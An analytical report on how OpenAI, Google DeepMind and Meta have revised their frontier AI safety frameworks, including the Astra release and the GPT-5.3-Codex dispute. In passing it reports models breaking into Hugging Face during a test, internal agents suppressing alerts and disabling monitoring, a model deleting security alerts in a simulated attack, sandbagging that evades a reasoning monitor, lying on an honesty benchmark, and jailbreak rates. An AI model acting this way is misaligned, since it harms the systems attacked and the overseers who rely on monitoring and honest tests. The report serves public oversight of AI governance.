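OpenAI has a reasonable case for no longer tracking ordinary political persuasion, whose effects are gradual and hard to measure. The case is much weaker for the model it described in 2023, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, and OpenAI did not explain why it no longer thought so. It could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with other dangers it could not yet measure well. Its research categories still cover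 two parts of the subject, deception by models and attacks that rely on tricking people.

Press accounts of the change can mislead. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as "a critical risk". In the framework, Critical is a capability level, and OpenAI had removed the whole persuasion category. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, 16 months after OpenAI removed it.

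The topic has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which covers "harmful manipulation". The document explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but OpenAI now has two, so it is unclear whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

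### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards for each launch the framework covers. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. It can reject their advice or decide without them, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

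Leadership had the same power in 2023, so version 2 did not weaken the group's formal authority, but it did remove some of the checks around the group. In version 1, leadership was to consult the board when choosing members, and a dedicated Preparedness team was to send the board a monthly report. Version 2 has neither provision. The board committee can still demand reports, but it has to recognize when it needs one.

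OpenAI's list of key changes has twelve entries. In it, OpenAI says it is giving less priority to safety drills, which version 1 recommended at least once a year. But the list does not mention that the monthly report, the consultation with the board and the independent audits were removed, so readers had to compare the two versions to find out. OpenAI also added a check to the new version, a promise to investigate when employees report that the company has broken its framework.

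### The clause about rivals

Section 4.3 of version 2 applies if another leading developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
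- OpenAI admits in public that it is making the change.
- To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this.

Suppose Northlight, the invented company, adopts this clause. Its filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a careless rival's filters stop 60%. Northlight could lower its figure to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that total risk had barely changed, since attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. The third condition therefore sets a minimum that depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are.

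Summaries of the clause tend to leave some of this out. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives only the condition about overall risk, which makes the clause sound more permissive than it is. OpenAI's own announcement includes all three conditions but mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, while under the framework, building one is enough. This difference matters because outsiders can hardly check what a rival has built but not released.

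A less noticeable provision also lets rivals influence OpenAI's decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and what is publicly known of their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protection for a new model, partly because similar models were already available, without formally using section 4.3.

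It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever invoked section 4.3. Doing so would require a public acknowledgement, and its main announcements about Astra in August and September 2026 contain none. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing its own safeguards. Nothing it has published shows how much rivals' models influenced that decision.

### Astra and the meaning of "halt"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

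On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to Astra, to rapid progress in its research and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

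These were real burdens, but OpenAI did not stop developing Astra. Some training and testing continued under the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. The framework's rule for Critical models is stronger, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

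OpenAI could answer that the rule applies to models that are Critical, and that until September 1 it had said only that Astra might be. It could also answer that it specified the necessary controls in August, while the work that fell short of them was paused. Both readings are defensible, but version 2 sets out controls only for High models. OpenAI described what it did for Astra in blog posts and a system card without adding a Critical standard to the framework, so outsiders cannot compare Astra's protections with a standard written beforehand. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so.

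OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, said that the model had crossed the threshold. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, apparently the one it had been holding back. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra two days later.

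| Area | Astra's classification at release |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High |

The first row partly reflects the 2025 revision. OpenAI described Astra as able to attack "many well-protected systems", which matches the newer wording. Under the 2023 wording, Astra might have received only a High rating, unless it also met the alternative test of carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal. A High rating would still have required OpenAI to reduce the risk to Medium before release, and no published result shows whether the safeguards achieved that.

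The evidence on whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient is mixed. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has further filters for requests the model does not refuse. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber tools, at first to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new checks might interrupt legitimate work.

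OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told each model to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time on one test, against nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", though it had no sign that the model does so unprompted. Still, the framework depends on capability tests, and a model that could deliberately fail them without detection would make every rating in the table less reliable.

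The biological rating also depended on a change of tests. In the same system card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical level and added three new ones. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of the resulting tests. OpenAI said the new tests were more relevant to the threat, and it published results from the retired tests one last time.

### The disputed team and the missing third version

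While OpenAI was dealing with Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) relayed the report for The Next Web on August 17 in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The two sides still disagree about whether the arrangement still amounts to a team, and outsiders can't settle that without knowing who coordinates the work from day to day.

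Under version 1, this would have been a question of compliance, because OpenAI had committed to a dedicated team with its own list of duties. Version 2 does not mention such a team, so even if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI did not break the framework in force.

In its August 18 post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already under way. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that by November 18 the company was using these safety cases and had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because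 it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, so the Critical threshold keeps its April 2025 wording. OpenAI's practice seems to have become stricter than the framework requires, at least during training. That is better for safety than the reverse, but the company can relax a practice without publishing a revision, and comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change.

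At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Common rules would remove that disadvantage, and with it much of the reason for a clause like section 4.3. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits. It suggested basing them partly on how well a model predicts text and published its own figures on that measure, but outsiders cannot verify those figures.

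## Releases that turned on the words "experimental" and "frontier"

A company can avoid a safety step without editing its framework by deciding that the framework's wording doesn't cover a launch, as the fictional company Northlight did with its "research preview". Google and OpenAI have made similar decisions about real models since early 2025.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and called it experimental. Within days, the company opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

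On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, attributed the missing report to the model's experimental status and said the model card would come with the production launch. Doshi said Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, but this release went to every free user.

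Google published the model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The card came out alongside a version labeled "Preview", which PauseAI considers essentially the same as the experimental one. The card did not mention outside testers until Google updated it on April 28, and the update did not name them.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne (telecomlive, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety pledge in UK*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments,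 and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had helped test them. The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Briefly, *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*). The signatories also argued that Google could not escape its obligations by calling a publicly accessible model experimental.

Google DeepMind said it had shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It gave the UK AI Security Institute access only after the release.

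In its defence, Google can point out that neither the Seoul commitment to report publicly nor a 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all "significant" new public releases sets a deadline. But without a deadline, a company could keep such a promise by publishing its report after withdrawing the model. The complaint about outside testing is harder to answer, because Google's first card did not address the subject. Google says the label delayed publication but not the tests, which makes the delay less dangerous. For those three weeks, though, outsiders had only Google's word that the tests had gone well.

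### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

On April 14, 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers without a system card and did not plan to publish one later. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

"Frontier" usually refers to the most capable current models. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the older GPT-4o at some tasks. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. But OpenAI also had a stronger reasoning model, o3, and published a system card for it the same month.

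When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it gave a fuller explanation, arguing that the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's head of safety systems acknowledged that the model raised substantial safety considerations but said they were different from those of frontier models, according to the news digest Briefly. The company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often.

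The day after GPT-4.1's launch, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release, giving o1 and o3 as examples without defining the term. It also covers any launch with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which it also leaves undefined. Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card was probably consistent with these rules, but they are loose enough that few omissions would clearly break them.

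OpenAI's argument works well for catastrophic risks, because a model weaker than one it has already tested is unlikely to bring a new danger of that kind. But people also read system cards for findings about behaviour, such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, and a less capable model can behave worse. Two outside teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford and the other at the security start-up SplxAI, independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than GPT-4o, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT 4.1*.

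### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

OpenAI published a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, so this time the dispute was about safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main cyber tests.

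OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes safeguards against malicious users, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who frequently use the model's riskier hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also held back full access for outside software, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

The Preparedness Framework also provides for safeguards against the model itself, in case it is misaligned and works against OpenAI from inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and had violated California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's response that the model did not need them because it had not demonstrated long-range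 autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Four passages of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Subject of the passage | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". Autonomy is not mentioned | The Midas Project's |
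| Risks of High cybersecurity capability | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | OpenAI's |
| Responses to long-range autonomy | OpenAI should require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area | Mostly the Midas Project's, though the column lists only "potential" responses |
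| Arguments that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm | OpenAI may argue that the model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as evidence | Partly OpenAI's |

The first two passages are in neighbouring columns of the same table. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition in the risk column to the safeguard column too, reasoning that the safeguards exist to prevent a risk that does not arise without autonomy. The Midas Project reads the safeguard requirement as written, without that condition. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and the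 researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's reading fits the framework's purpose, but the text better supports the Midas Project's. Under the fourth passage, even the stricter reading would have let OpenAI rely on the model's lack of autonomy, but only if it supported that claim with tests in a safeguards report. OpenAI would have struggled to do this. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

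The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. In one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored security alerts, and deleted the alerts. Yet it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security firm Irregular. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, but seldom acted deceptively. OpenAI may well have been right that the model lacked the necessary autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because its previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

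OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the missing condition before the launch and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI disclosed its reading only on release day, in a note near the end of the system card. The card's introduction says that the High classification was "activating the associated safeguards", so anyone who read only the introduction could have concluded that all the safeguards were in place. Ten months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised.

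After the complaint, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a similar complaint about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts models into three tiers for risks such as loss of control, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published the tiers for these models. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The framework leaves some room for interpretation, since OpenAI promises in it to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

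California did sue OpenAI on November 16, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is close to the danger described in the disputed clause, although nothing in the report connects it to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

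### Exemptions for an updated model and a coding model

Gallagher, whose essay draws on the Midas Project's research, describes two more launches that depended on whether a rule applied. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations.

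A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. The evidence is circumstantial, but even if Google's explanation is true, a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. The limit does little to constrain xAI if the company can decide after testing which models it covers.

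### Less time for testing

Press reports from the same period suggest that OpenAI was also shortening the tests it did run. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the tests as less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and that one current tester called the new approach "reckless". Sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

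Eight sources is a good number for a story of this kind, though they were anonymous. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because the six months seems to be the length of a whole testing programme, while "days" is how long particular testers were given.

In its revised Preparedness Framework, published four days after the report, OpenAI gave its reasons for the faster pace. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, and that more frequent releases required "scalable evaluations", meaning automated tests, with periodic deeper studies to check them. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, but they are less useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

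The GPT-5.3-Codex system card mentions five system cards, including its own, from April 2025 to February 2026, or about one every two and a half months. Adding GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI uses for comparison, brings the average gap below two months. At that pace, a test as long as GPT-4's would have continued through several later releases.

According to the same card, OpenAI fitted slower human testing into this schedule by using earlier models, from GPT-5.2 in December to GPT-5.2-Codex in January. Outside experts spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor meant to block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much, which is reasonable because the monitor is a separate system. The experts found six complete universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI decided its other safeguards were enough to launch without delay. The UK AI Security Institute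 developed another jailbreak with only about ten hours of manual work. It succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

Safety reports have also arrived at very different times.

| Launch | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card |
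| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | February 12, 2026 | None of its own. Google published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |

These are mostly launches that drew complaints, so they cannot show how often companies publish late or whether the delays are getting longer.

More recent evidence suggests that OpenAI has partly slowed down. Its security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It still launched a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. Neither the August account of the delays nor the November statement gives the number of days testers had with each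 model, which is needed to tell whether the cuts to testing time reported in 2025 have been reversed.

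## Google DeepMind's and Meta's promises to stop at danger thresholds

Google DeepMind and Meta have also rewritten their rules on when to stop. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade AI companies, concluded that both had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause as their models approached danger thresholds. The index attributes the specific charges to one reviewer, who thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pledge and that Meta had backslid.

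The companies' documents support the charge against Google DeepMind better than the one against Meta. Google DeepMind deleted its promise to pause development. Meta dropped the word "Stop" but still promises not to continue developing its most dangerous models until it has validated safeguards.

### How Google DeepMind's hold disappeared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and uses early warning tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to run these tests each time a model's effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model triggered an alert before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or add protocols such as more precise tests.

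The second option meant that Google DeepMind did not have to pause after an alert. But whichever option it chose had to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate protection against theft, and that the company did not deploy a model past a threshold without appropriate safeguards on its use.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals matter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
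| 1.0 (May 2024) | Google DeepMind "would" hold deployment or development, or add protocols that keep unprotected models below the threshold | No provision | Not stated |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve" a hold | Adopting the protocols "may depend" on whether others do | Corporate bodies, with three councils as examples |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | No mention of a hold. No external release until Google approves a safety case | Rivals' models help determine what risk is acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" |
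| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) greatly weakened the company's promise to stop. It made a hold an optional part of a response plan. It also dropped the guarantee that no model would reach a threshold without appropriate security, and instead listed security levels that the company recommended to the whole field. Seven months later, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) deleted the remaining sentence about a hold, but this changed little because the hold was already optional.

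The rule on releases held up better. Since version 2.0, an internal Google body has had to approve a safety case before the company releases a model that has crossed a misuse threshold. At first the rule covered only "general availability", meaning public releases intended for production use without significant restrictions. A release labeled experimental, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was, could have fallen outside the rule even if the model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 extended the rule to external deployments in general.

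The *Frontier Safety Framework* also still limits development indirectly. Under version 3.1 (2026), further development of a model past a weapons threshold is acceptable if the model's weights are secure enough. Filters against misuse are not required until external release, which is reasonable because outsiders cannot use the model before then. Google DeepMind does not say what it would do if a model's security fell short, although stopping development would be the natural consequence. Version 3.1 did make the conditions firmer by removing "for example" from the phrase that introduced them in 3.0, "if, for example".

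The reviewer's word "voided" is therefore fair for the explicit promise about development, but too strong for the framework as a whole.

### Rivals as part of acceptable risk

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies, because some safeguards do society much less good unless everyone with equally dangerous models applies them. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment. But Google DeepMind attached the condition to the framework's protocols in general, without specifying how many rivals would have to fall short or by how much.

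Google DeepMind removed that condition in version 3.0 and instead began considering rivals when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. When it judges the safeguards on a release, it can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It can also accept security that only matches what other developers apply to similar models.

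Google DeepMind's reasoning for lowering security shifted between versions 2.0 and 3.0, as a change in its example shows. Version 2.0 already allowed the company to lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than widely available ones. Its example was that the available models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", which would be evidence that the capability was less dangerous than feared. In version 3.0, the example became public models with weaker security, which could exist even if the capability is as dangerous as feared and a rival has been careless with it.

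Suppose Google DeepMind is training a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, and a rival already sells a similar model with weak filters and ordinary security. Version 1.0 required Google DeepMind to make sure its own protections were ready. Under version 2.0, it could have cited the rival as a reason not to follow its protocols. Under version 3.1, it could finish training if its security matched the rival's, and release the model if the governance function agreed that the release added little risk.

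OpenAI's clause about rivals requires the company to announce any reduction in safeguards and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind promises neither, but it does leave the comparison with rivals' public models out of its considerations for deploying models that accelerate or automate AI research. Its allowance for matching others' security still applies to those models.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who served on the index's panel, wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Google DeepMind's framework is less permissive, because someone at Google must still find the risk acceptable. But if "acceptable" can mean "little worse than what is already available", the company could approve a model that is dangerous in absolute terms.

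### Missing names and missing reasons

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It removed these names in version 3.0. The change log in version 3.1 lists a new description of internal governance, but that description names no committee or executive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an overall improvement but the governance section "thin". The index similarly finds it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of Google's executives.

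None of the four versions contains a reason for dropping the hold. Version 3.0 lists its predecessors by date without describing any changes. Version 3.1 has the first change log, but its entries for earlier versions are blank. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it described the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". Proportionality supports matching safeguards to the danger, so it is a weak argument for deleting a promise about the most severe dangers the framework covers.

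### What Google DeepMind added

The same revisions strengthened other parts of the framework. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory, but a model that crosses it needs an approved safety case before external release.

Version 3.0 also extended the approval rule to Google's large-scale internal use of models that substantially accelerate AI research. This new restriction is useful because such a model could cause harm before it is released to customers. Version 3.1 instead applies the rule to "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. The rule now covers a small team doing sensitive work but may miss widespread use for ordinary tasks.

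Google DeepMind took longer to make misalignment a firm part of the framework. It listed misalignment as future work in 2024, added an exploratory section in version 2.0, and called that section "illustrative only" in version 3.0. In version 3.1, it set a working threshold that covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their circumstances that the company cannot rule out that they would undermine human control. Google DeepMind will assess such models periodically and add safeguards if the risk from using them internally would be unacceptable without them.

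In the same version, it dropped a higher level for models that might undermine control even while their reasoning was being monitored. It had planned research for that level but had never had a safeguard for it. In the change log, the company recorded merging misalignment and AI research into one risk area, but not removing the level.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons and misalignment. It raised the recommended security for the misuse thresholds to a level meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

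However, the threshold for accelerating AI research became vaguer. The 2024 version gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, and version 2.0 gave doubling the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

### Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

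Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which ends with a change log showing the revised wording.

| Rule | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard for the upper two thresholds | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response at the Critical threshold | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
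| Response at the High threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

The new labels sound much more permissive than the rules they describe. At the Critical threshold, Meta will continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". If those safeguards are not ready, "Develop with Mitigations" has the same effect as "Stop". Meta also writes that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

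The new standard also applies to more models. Under Meta's definitions, a model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor" and substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". A model that sped up one difficult step in making a weapon could meet the second definition but not the first.

Meta's summary table allows development of a Critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the main text's "moderate or lower". The table also requires security at the Critical threshold only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, Meta does not attach that qualification to the less dangerous High threshold.

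How much the rule restrains Meta depends mostly on what counts as a validated safeguard. In one example, Meta would want a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test of information that could support biological weapons. Under typical jailbreak attacks, the required share falls to 40%, so a model could meet this part of the standard while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts. Meta says it may set stricter requirements for more capable models, and it also requires strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack.

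Meta's cybersecurity test gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and promises to hold the planned deployment until Meta has completed harder tests. This is a clearer commitment to wait than anything in Google DeepMind's current framework. The 75% threshold also contradicts the index's criticism that Meta leaves its thresholds "undisclosed", although Meta does withhold the details of its threat scenarios.

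### Rivals, decision-makers and reasons at Meta

The index's reviewers complained that all the developers excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. Meta's current framework contains no such clause, but rivals can still affect its measurements. When Meta tests how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, the comparison group may use "existing AI models", so the measured effect will shrink as rivals' models improve. Meta partly avoids this problem in its cybersecurity scenarios, which compare a model's effect with what attackers could do without frontier AI.

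The 2026 version specifies who makes the decisions, which the change log lists as an addition. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level. One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, but another requires approval from the chief AI officer, who supervises the director. The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no vote on individual models.

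Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and said that it strengthened decisions about deployment. The broader standard and the named decision-makers support that description, but Meta gave no reason in the announcement for replacing "Stop". In the framework, Meta promises to justify each modification in its change log, but the log describes the new labels without justifying them. The log also omits version 1.1 of the old framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates to July 14, 2025.

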